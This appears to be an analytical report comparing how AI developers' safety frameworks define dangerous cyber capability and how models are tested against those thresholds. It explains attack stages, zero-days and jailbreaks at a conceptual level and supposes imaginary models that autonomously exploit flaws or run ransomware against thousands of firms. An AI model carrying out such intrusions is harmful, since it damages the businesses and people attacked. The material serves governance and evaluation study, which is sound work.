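# Cyber capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks, and how the models of 2025 approached them

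## What safety frameworks are and the cyber terms they use

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer names the abilities that would make its models dangerous and commits to protections for any model that has them. Anthropic calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. These policies cover a few very large dangers, most often cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and the automation of AI research. Hacking has become the most pressing of these. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its framework and a rating it had given no model before.

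Developers need such a policy because they cannot predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. Anthropic compared this to making cars if each new model of car had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. The carmaker would want to test every new car for unexpected powers and decide beforehand what to do if it found one.

### The basic promise

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the core of a framework as a conditional commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must hold the model back until they are ready. The level of capability that triggers this requirement is the threshold. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or securing its weights (the numbers that make up the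 trained model).

The Carnegie paper gives an example about weapons rather than hacking. If a model could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably keeps determined users from getting that coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Both conditions are necessary because users can often get past a model's refusals with the right pattern of prompts, known as a jailbreak, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release such a model, or even keep a copy.

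The delay gives the promise its force but also makes it expensive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) extends the promise to training, committing the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until it has measures that keep the risk acceptable. Still, people who disagree about how near the danger is can make the same conditional commitment. Someone who thinks dangerous models are a year away expects to need the safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models will never come expects to pay for little more than tests.

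The weakness of these frameworks is that developers assess their own work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that a company may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so place it below the company's own threshold.

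The idea of a safety framework dates from 2023, when METR, a research group then called ARC Evals, was advising companies on it. Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy that September, with a series of "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on US biosafety rules for handling dangerous germs. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should contain. After readers raised concerns, METR revised the page to clarify that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and was not offering them as a substitute for regulation. OpenAI published its first version in December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework that Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described as exploratory in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*.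 Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, with Anthropic's at version 2.2, OpenAI's at version 2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists a few signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, as having published none. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era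 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a further revision, and a California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

### Four kinds of threshold

Developers had four kinds of trigger to choose from for their conditional promises. The easiest to measure is compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Under a compute threshold, every model trained with more than a set amount gets extra scrutiny. This is useful because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that the link is loose. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute than people once expected, while some very large models may have only harmless skills. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic,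 Google and OpenAI, regards compute as a first filter at best.

A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what people care about. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from cybercrime in which the chance that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. They reasonably consider this more principled than a rule about abilities, but the numbers are hard to set. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted attacks, and attackers adapt, which makes their behaviour harder to predict than mechanical failure.

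Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two. They use what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without human help, as the sign of danger. Testers can check for an ability, at least roughly, before it has harmed anyone, and it is a better indicator of danger than a count of calculations. The Forum gives this compromise as the reason most developers settled on capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve frameworks.

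An outcome threshold starts with a result the developer wants to prevent. The developer writes scenarios that would lead to that result and asks whether its model would make one of them possible when existing tools would not. Meta's framework uses this method, which keeps the focus on the harm but depends on someone thinking of the right scenarios.

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who can use it. The same hacking skill poses a different risk in a model limited to a few security teams than in one whose weights anyone can download. Developers can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold, but they must judge whether the safeguards around it reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found this two-step arrangement to be typical.

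### Severe harm

Developers decide which abilities need a threshold by working backwards from a scale of damage. OpenAI calls this scale "severe harm" and defines it as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's 2023 policy used nearly the same figures to define catastrophe, and counted only damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

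This is a high threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the British government's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes at least 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, so OpenAI's economic figure is at least several times larger. A ransomware attack that closes a group of hospitals for a week, or a theft of millions of customer records, would normally fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says it deliberately set the threshold high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety measures cover smaller harms.

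Hacking might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage through a single attack on a power grid, or through a very large number of middling attacks, each by a different novice using the same model, none of which would count as severe alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists as an open question how to define help that accumulates across many attackers, as opposed to help that lets one attacker cause enormous damage. OpenAI's framework covers the accumulating kind, since one of the risks it tracks is that automation will multiply the volume of existing attacks until defenders can no longer hold attackers off as well as they do now.

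### An intrusion, step by step

An ordinary break-in helps show what a model would have to do to cause such damage. Security specialists use the term "kill chain" for the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. For example, a criminal group might want to shut down an electricity company's computers.

The attack begins with reconnaissance. The attackers use public sources to learn what they can about who works at the company, which of its machines face the internet, and what software those machines run. To get in, they may trick an employee into giving up a password or opening a malicious attachment, or they may use a flaw in the company's software. For that they need an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the flaw to make a system do what its owner forbids.

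A zero-day is a software flaw that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, or an exploit for such a flaw. Many other exploits use flaws that the software's maker has already fixed, so they work only against customers who have not installed the fix. A company that installs every update on release day is still vulnerable to a zero-day. OpenAI counts attacks that use new zero-days among the most serious because they are scarce and unpredictable.

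Once inside, the attackers usually have only limited access, such as one clerk's account. They look for a careless setting, a stored password or a second flaw that will give them an administrator's powers, a step called privilege escalation. They then move from machine to machine towards the ones they want, which is called lateral movement, while trying to stay hidden. Finally, they copy the data, encrypt it for ransom, or switch the machines off.

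An attack fails if defenders break any one link in this chain. A hardened target is a system whose owner has made each link difficult with good current security practice. Its software is up to date, logging in takes more than a password, and access to one part of the network does not give access to all the others. Developers rely on the term in their thresholds although, as the Forum concedes, they agree little on what counts as good practice. A model that can break into a neglected server may be useless against a hardened target, so whether it reaches a threshold can depend heavily on how "hardened" is defined.

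Uplift is the improvement a model makes to what an attacker could already do with search engines, textbooks, hacking tools and other existing help. A model that recites a public manual provides almost no uplift. The amount also depends on who receives the help and where they were stuck. A novice who can write a convincing phishing message but doesn't know how to gain administrator privileges gets a great deal of uplift from a model that can do that step, while an expert only saves some hours. The Forum therefore advises developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers, and to concentrate their safeguards there.

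In the most automated case, the model carries out the whole attack chain from a general instruction, with no human guiding it. Software can attack many targets in parallel, without a human crew's need for sleep or its limit on how many victims it can handle at once. Developers therefore treat full automation as a danger in itself, rather than just a greater degree of help to attackers.

### Dual use

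Defenders use nearly all of these skills too. If a model reads the code of a widely used program and finds that it fails to check the length of an incoming message, so that an overlong one can overwrite the program's memory, the work of finding that flaw is the same whoever asked for it. An attacker would go on to write an exploit and a defender a repair, but defenders often write exploits as well, to prove that the flaw is real and that the repair works. Companies also hire testers to break into their networks using every step described above. Unlike criminals, these testers have permission, but a model may not be able to tell that from the request.

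OpenAI defines its cybersecurity category to cover the ability to assist both defence and offence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) also describes more capable models as able to strengthen defences and to enable attacks at new speed and scale. This makes safeguards harder to design, because a model that refuses every request to find a flaw denies help to maintainers as well as attackers, and leaves the flaw for someone else to find.

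Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends largely on timing. Finding a new flaw helps defenders only after someone has written a fix and users have installed it, while an attacker needs just one unpatched system. Defenders who get a capable model first can use the head start to find and fix flaws. This is the reasoning behind trusted access, the practice of giving stronger cyber abilities only to vetted users such as security teams. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as attackers and defenders improve. The Forum observes that a capability that looks advanced today may become routine defensive practice later, and that a system considered hardened this year may not be considered hardened next year.

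## How developers define a dangerous level of cyber capability

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have each described a different level of hacking ability at which they would treat a model as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' wordings as they stood in January 2026. The table below condenses that comparison and adds dates from three of the documents: OpenAI's framework of April 2025, Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September.

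| Developer | Level | What the model can do | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Removes bottlenecks that stop attackers scaling up, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | From April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems with no human involved, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal alone | From April 2025; restated August 2026 |
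| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" | From September 2025; same wording in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Cyber operations (watched, no threshold) | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits | In the May 2025 policy; no cyber threshold in July 2026 |
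| Meta | Cyber 1 | Automatically breaks into a company-sized network that has best-practice protection, from start to finish | As of January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | As of January 2026 |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams at scale | As of January 2026 |
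| Microsoft | Low | Helps gather public information about threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | As of January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Medium | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple phishing or spoofing by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets | As of January 2026 |
| Microsoft | High | Gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | As of January 2026 |
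| Microsoft | Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enables well-resourced experts to use novel, effective strategies against hardened targets | As of January 2026 |
| Amazon | One level | Gives a moderately skilled attacker enough help, beyond public research and tools, to find new high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | As of January 2026 |

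In December 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, and xAI's Risk Management Framework. xAI is not in the Forum's table, which compares only the Forum's member firms.

### How the wordings changed

Google DeepMind has rewritten its cyber thresholds twice. The company calls a threshold a Critical Capability Level, or CCL, and defines it as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. Its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) had two CCLs for hacking. A model reached "cyber autonomy" if it could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security. It reached "cyber enablement" if it could let an amateur carry out a sophisticated and severe attack, such as one that disrupts critical national infrastructure.

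In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) restated both levels in terms of cost. Cyber autonomy meant drastically reducing the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations. The other level, now called "cyber uplift", no longer mentioned amateurs. It meant helping with high-impact attacks enough to cut the costs or resources an attacker needed by a factor of ten or more. The company's explanation now referred to "fairly well-resourced" attackers going after governments, critical businesses and infrastructure.

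Seven months later, version 3.0 dropped the level for weakly defended organisations and the tenfold figure, leaving only the level in the table. A Google model released in 2025 could therefore have been subject to any of three definitions, depending on the month. Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), kept the cyber wording but recommended stronger security. The company also introduced lower tiers, for harm that is significant but not severe, for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for hacking.

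Google DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" below each CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Under version 3.1, if a model reaches the alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the CCL, with acceptable risk, the response may include updating the threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was badly placed, but it also lets the company move a threshold after a model has reached it.

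OpenAI's wording has changed less. In August 2026 it restated the Critical threshold from its April 2025 text almost word for word. Eleven days later it was rewriting the whole framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI also reused the two definitions in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Tier 2 of "cyber offense" in that document largely repeats High, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. But the document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, far below the Preparedness Framework's line for severe harm. OpenAI probably did not derive the definitions from either framework's loss figure, since it uses them for losses hundreds of times apart.

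### Anthropic's missing threshold

Anthropic had no capability threshold for cyber operations in 2025, although the Forum's table lists it as having one, like the other developers. Its policy paired thresholds with safeguards only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for the automation of AI research. A model that crossed one of those thresholds needed a higher "AI Safety Level" standard, a set package of protections. Cyber operations was the only item on a separate list of abilities that might need stronger protection but for which Anthropic could not yet name a threshold or a safeguard.

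For cyber capability, Anthropic promised to consult experts, run tests, record any notable results, and consider giving different users different levels of access. It did not say whether it would run the tests before or after releasing a model. This is a weak promise, because a company that tests after release may learn of a danger only when customers already have the model. Anthropic did not yet set a threshold because the right one was unclear, and because evidence might show, by the time models had the ability, that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same skills.

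*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In 2025 the policy defined no such level for hacking ability, so hacking ability could not trigger the pause. Anthropic's dated history of the policy records several changes to the weapons and AI research thresholds between March 2025 and May 2026, but none that adds or removes a cyber threshold.

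The 2026 rewrite did not add a cyber threshold. In version 3.4, effective in July 2026, Anthropic lists four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key fields. The last could cover hacking indirectly, since Anthropic recommends that a developer with such a model show that no user has become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But a model reaches that threshold through its skill at research. Anthropic also now uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, which would exclude nearly any conceivable cyberattack.

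Anthropic takes cyber risk seriously in other documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet the Californian law, covers cyber offence and has a tiered system for rating models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for large developers that would address four catastrophic risks, including cyber. It is odd for a company to want lawmakers to treat hacking as a catastrophic risk while its own main safety policy sets no threshold for it.

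### Unskilled attackers and unattended attacks

According to the Frontier Model Forum, most of the thresholds treat a model as dangerous if it lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or if it can run an attack from beginning to end without a human. Few people can mount a sophisticated intrusion today, so a model that helps others do so would multiply the number of attackers. Automation would let each attacker run many more attacks.

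A model could have one ability without the other. It might guide a beginner through every step of an intrusion but lose track of the task when working alone for six hours. Another might break into poorly maintained servers all day without help, using techniques that any beginner could find in a tutorial.

Developers give very different weight to automation and to the attacker's skill. OpenAI's cyber thresholds are almost entirely about automation and mention no particular kind of user, although its biological weapons threshold, in the same table, is about how much a model helps "novice" users compared with the tools of 2021. Microsoft grades its upper levels by the attacker's skill. Amazon combines the two, since its threshold is a model that lets an attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking automate the exploitation. Google DeepMind's 2024 text had one level for each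 idea. Its current text mentions neither and refers only to the resulting harm, so the consensus that the Forum describes fits the 2024 text better than the current one, which is the version in the Forum's table.

Any threshold about uplift also needs a baseline. Google DeepMind compares the model with a world that has no generative AI. Amazon compares it with other "publicly available research or tools", which could well include rival companies' models. On that reading, a model might cross Amazon's threshold in January and an identical one fall short of it in June, because a competitor had released something similar in March. Google DeepMind's baseline does not drift in this way. (The company does take rivals' models into account later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.)

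### The undefined words

The most common vague terms are "significant" and its near-synonyms "meaningful" and "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much uplift is too much, and that this makes thresholds hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the April 2025 version, finds it unclear whether the biology threshold requires a model to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Microsoft's term "low-skilled actor" has the same ambiguity.

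Google DeepMind was the only developer to give a number, a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. If an attack used to cost $2 million, a model that cut the cost to $200,000 would qualify. This threshold was crude, because a threefold saving on an attack against a power grid matters much more than a tenfold saving on a trivial attack. But testers could at least try to measure whether a model met it.

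Its replacement, "additional expected harm at severe scale", is closer to what people care about but much harder to define precisely. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $300 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%. The added expected harm is 0.5% of $300 billion, or $1.5 billion a year. If that added amount must itself be severe, the model falls short of OpenAI's figure for severe harm by a factor of more than a hundred (Google DeepMind gives no figure). If the model only has to make severe attacks somewhat more likely, it qualifies, and so would almost any model that is good at hacking. The second reading seems more natural to me, but the decision then depends entirely on how "sufficient" is interpreted.

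OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and its Critical threshold refers to "hardened" ones. Presumably the first means a competently run company and the second something more like a bank, but OpenAI does not spell out the difference. A firm of 300 people might patch its laptops every week and make staff log in with a phone code, but have forgotten about an old test server that still faces the internet. An auditor with a checklist might call this firm hardened, though an attacker who found the server would not. Meta is more concrete than the others, giving full patching and multi-factor login as examples of the protection it has in mind. The firm would not meet that standard because of the forgotten server.

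"Operationally relevant" presumably means that an attacker could use the flaw in a real operation, not just to crash a program in a laboratory. OpenAI's wording for High does not mention zero-days, which leaves open whether the flaw has to be new. A model that automatically exploits last year's published flaws on unpatched machines could qualify. But OpenAI's document for regulators includes "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws among its examples for the matching tier, which suggests a stricter reading. For Critical, OpenAI requires zero-days "of all severity levels", which probably means flaws up to and including the most severe. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude a model that found only the most severe flaws.

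"End-to-end" covers the whole chain of an attack, from reconnaissance to the final damage. It is less clear where the chain begins (for example, whether the attacker may supply a stolen password) and how much human help is allowed. The Forum describes most frameworks as covering attacks that are "fully, or mostly" automated. Counting only fully automated attacks would miss most of the danger from a model that does 39 of the 40 steps in an intrusion and leaves a human one step that takes five minutes. One criminal using that model could get through 96 victims in an eight-hour day.

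### OpenAI's second description of High

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) explains High in different words from the framework. A model counts as High if it can build a zero-day exploit that works remotely against a well-defended system, or if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Whether this is a higher bar than the framework's depends on which ability a model has.

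The December description is stricter than the framework about finding and exploiting flaws. It requires that the flaw be unknown to defenders, that the exploit work remotely, and that the target be well defended. The framework has none of these conditions for a model that automates the exploitation of flaws, so a model that is very good at attacking old, unpatched servers might count as High under the framework but not under the December description. The new conditions also bring High close to Critical, which differs mainly in requiring exploits of all severities for many critical systems, with no human involved.

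For intrusions, the December description mostly sets a lower bar than OpenAI's framework, because helping a human is enough. Under the framework, a High model removes bottlenecks "including by" automating operations. The critical commentary treats automation as a requirement, but "including by" makes it an example, and a model might also remove a bottleneck by helping with the one step that a human team cannot manage. The December description does, however, require the intrusion to be complex and stealthy, so help with a quick, noisy break-in would not count.

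The December wording probably makes High easier to reach, since a model can usually assist with a job before it can do the whole job alone. But that wording appeared in a blog post, and the Forum's January 2026 comparison still lists the April text as OpenAI's threshold.

### Three invented models

Three imaginary models show how far the definitions differ in practice.

The flaw-finding model finds hundreds of unknown flaws in the code of popular programs and writes working exploits for them without help. But it soon gets lost inside a real network and cannot complete an intrusion.

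The expert's assistant is useless to beginners, but it cuts the time an experienced crew needs to break into a well-defended company from eight weeks to one.

Given a single instruction, the small-firm raider searches the internet for companies with outdated software, breaks in through known flaws, encrypts their files and demands a ransom. It cannot get into a well-defended network. It attacks 20,000 firms and costs each $50,000, a total of $1 billion.

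| Threshold | Flaw finder | Expert's assistant | Small-firm raider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Yes | Unclear under the framework; yes under the December description | Probably under the framework; no under the December description |
| OpenAI Critical | Possibly | No | No |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
| Meta | Cyber 2, if defenders are slower | None | None |
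| Microsoft | Critical, and probably High | Critical, if the strategies are novel | Possibly High |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 watch list | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The flaw finder crosses the most thresholds. It could reach OpenAI's Critical level even if it couldn't complete an intrusion, because zero-day exploits for enough hardened critical systems would suffice. Microsoft rates helping a low-skilled person exploit major flaws as Critical, but rates helping the same person carry out a highly destructive attack only as High, although the destructive attack sounds worse.

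Nearly every answer would change if the flaw finder found the same flaws but could not write exploits. It would then probably cross none of the thresholds of OpenAI, Meta or Amazon, which all require both discovery and exploitation. It would still be useful to a criminal group with its own exploit writers.

The expert's assistant lets the crew work eight times as fast. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 rule, it would have fallen just short of the tenfold threshold unless the crew's other costs fell further. Under the September rule, the speed-up matters only if it raises the risk of severe harm, which it plausibly would if the crew could attack eight times as many well-defended companies. Meta's and Amazon's thresholds don't cover this model, because Meta's first two levels concern automation and Amazon's threshold concerns moderately skilled attackers.

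OpenAI's definition of High capability does not clearly cover the small-firm raider, a model that automates whole attacks on small firms using known flaws. Automating the whole attack is not enough by itself, because these firms are not reasonably hardened targets. Yet OpenAI explains the danger at the High level by saying that automation will greatly increase the volume of existing attacks, which is what the raider does. The model meets the definition only if known flaws count as "operationally relevant", or if the opening words about removing bottlenecks are given full weight.

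The raider's damage is also small by the standards of these frameworks. At $50,000 per firm, it would have to hit four million firms to cause $200 billion in damage. The threshold in OpenAI's legal document is lower, at $1 billion, which would take 20,000 break-ins. But that threshold applies to a single incident, and whether 20,000 break-ins count as one could be disputed.

Google DeepMind's first two versions were written with almost this model in mind.

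Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for large reductions in the cost of attacking organisations with limited security. The company explained that people with little expertise could already attack such organisations, but that automation would make the attacks cheaper and allow them at scale. A raider released in August 2025 would have crossed that threshold, but one released in October would probably have crossed none. Google DeepMind gives no reason for the change in its list of past versions.

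### Skilled attackers and the height of the bar

Many of the thresholds do not cover a model that assists experts because most developers had less skilled attackers in mind. The Frontier Model Forum observes that the frameworks concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced groups, such as the state-backed teams known as advanced persistent threats. Microsoft's Critical level is a partial exception. The Forum suggests that such groups may gain less from a model at first and may pay more attention to international norms, but it concedes that they may also be the most capable of causing the greatest harm.

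There is a case for including professional teams in the definition of a dangerous capability. A beginner who gets an excellent exploit from a model will probably fail at some other step of the attack, while a professional team can already do the other steps. A modest improvement at the team's one weak point could therefore lead to more damage than a large improvement for a thousand beginners.

Critics also argue that the thresholds are too high. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold "extremely high", and warns that AI might enormously strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. The commentary adds that hacking was the only category in which reaching High clearly triggered protections against a misaligned model, so setting the cyber threshold too high would delay those protections too. But it considers the stakes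 of misuse relatively low for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because people would probably notice small-scale abuse before large-scale abuse, and the developer could then withdraw the model.

OpenAI set its threshold high to keep attention on the gravest risks, and it reserves Critical for a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In August 2026, sixteen months after publishing the definition, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Models improved very quickly in those months, so this does not prove the threshold was low, but a developer that treated Critical as a distant prospect in 2025 would have had little time to prepare.

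In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind described its capability levels as deliberately conservative, because it was unclear how much real-world harm would follow from reaching them. It also expected defenders to improve as models did, and saw this as a reason against security measures that would slow innovation.

Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that AI was moving too fast for it to give highly specific details in advance about which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. It admitted that, with this flexibility, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The Forum wants developers to agree on what "significant" uplift and "state of the art" security mean. Fast progress is a poor reason to leave definitions blank, because developers can revise them often. Meta's framework, for example, gives two examples of good protection,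 full patching and multi-factor login, in four words, and the company can change them whenever security practice changes.

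## How tests decide whether a model has reached a threshold

No test measures a threshold directly. OpenAI's High level, for example, requires that a model remove a bottleneck for real attackers. A developer can count how many hacking exercises a model solves, but has to interpret the results to judge whether the model meets that requirement. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both start with automated scores, and people decide the final rating.

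### From a score to a rating

OpenAI begins with "scalable evaluations", automated tests cheap enough to repeat for every new model. For each test it sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. Setting the score beforehand helps because a company with a finished model and a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews a Capabilities Report, which contains the results and anything that affects how to interpret them. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which is slower and more expensive work such as study by human experts or tests by an outside organisation.

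The group can depart from the indicative scores. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. Some discretion is unavoidable, since a model might pass by luck or fail because the testing software crashed. But the framework does not include the indicative scores for hacking, so nobody can use it to work out how much the group's judgement changed the outcome in a given case.

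This process covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) that it uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance. An old model needs new tests if the company changes how people can use it, for instance by letting customers train it further.

Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, to help show whether the model has crossed the alert threshold for a Critical Capability Level (CCL). The gap between the alert threshold and the CCL is a safety buffer, which should be wide enough that a model won't reach the CCL before the next full assessment. The buffer has to be wider if models improve quickly or the company tests them rarely. If progress makes the buffer too narrow, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert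 threshold.

Once a model crosses the alert threshold, Google's experts, and sometimes outside ones, assess how close it is to the CCL. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), this assessment includes a safety margin for errors in the tests and in the company's understanding of how attacks happen. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, it says so and applies safeguards accordingly. This approach rightly requires the developer to show that a model falls short of the CCL, though a developer can still accept weak evidence that it does.

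### What each kind of test can show

The easiest tests to run are sets of security questions, often multiple-choice, that a computer can mark in minutes. They measure a model's knowledge of security. Google treats the knowledge measured by similar biology tests as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. The same presumably holds for hacking, since far more people can define privilege escalation than can carry it out.

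In a capture-the-flag exercise, or CTF, the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. This might involve breaking badly designed encryption or taking a program apart. Marking is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum points out that CTFs differ from real attacks because testers tell the model exactly what to look for. The model can also assume that a way in exists, which a real attacker can't do.

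Other tests use flaws from real software. CVE-Bench, which the Forum lists among the benchmarks that OpenAI cites, is named after the public catalogue of known flaws. A model that does well on such tasks can turn a known flaw into a working attack, but it may still be unable to find a previously unknown one (a zero-day). Known flaws are all an attacker needs to target small firms that haven't patched their software.

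A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, in which the model has to connect the steps of an attack. A model can be good at each step and still fail on a range because it loses track of a password it found two hours earlier or keeps returning to a dead end. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds ranges in which the attack begins after the intruder has gained initial access. For a long time, AISI's ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

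Security experts can also question and direct a model themselves, which is called red-teaming. An expert can follow up a surprising answer and discover an ability that nobody had thought to test for. But two experts will take different routes, so it is hard to tell whether this year's model did better than last year's.

Only a controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, give one the model and the other only search engines and ordinary tools, and set both the same tasks. If 12 of 60 novices complete an intrusion with the model and 3 of 60 without it, the model has quadrupled the success rate. Developers need this evidence most because most cyber thresholds concern uplift to some degree, but trials require participants and take months. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro for biological risk in November 2025, it had preliminary results from such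 a trial, but on earlier models. For hacking, it relied mainly on exercises the model did alone.

### Google's cyber tests for Gemini 3 Pro

Google started with more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. It divided each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and asked one or two experts what each phase had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The tests are meant to show how much of that cost a given model would remove.

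Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $400,000 is spent on writing exploits. If a model wrote all the exploits for free, the attack would still cost $600,000. Until September 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold specified a tenfold reduction in cost. To achieve that here, a model would have to save the attackers $900,000, so it would have to be useful in nearly every phase of the attack.

Google derived four "key skills" from these attacks: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden. It then worked with an outside firm on two sets of challenges. The older set has 50 challenges, each testing one bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Google rates 12 of them as hard for an experienced professional. The newer set has 13 challenges, each a whole attack in which the model might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw, map what lies behind it, and then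 exploit another flaw.

The model can run commands and scripts and search the web, and the testing software prompts it to make and revise plans. It gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and a single success counts as solving it. This rule can credit a model with solving challenges it rarely succeeds at. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts, but an 87% chance in 200. The rule is fair for finding flaws in a downloaded program, since an attacker can try 200 times in private. It is less realistic for attacks on a live network, where failed attempts might alert someone.

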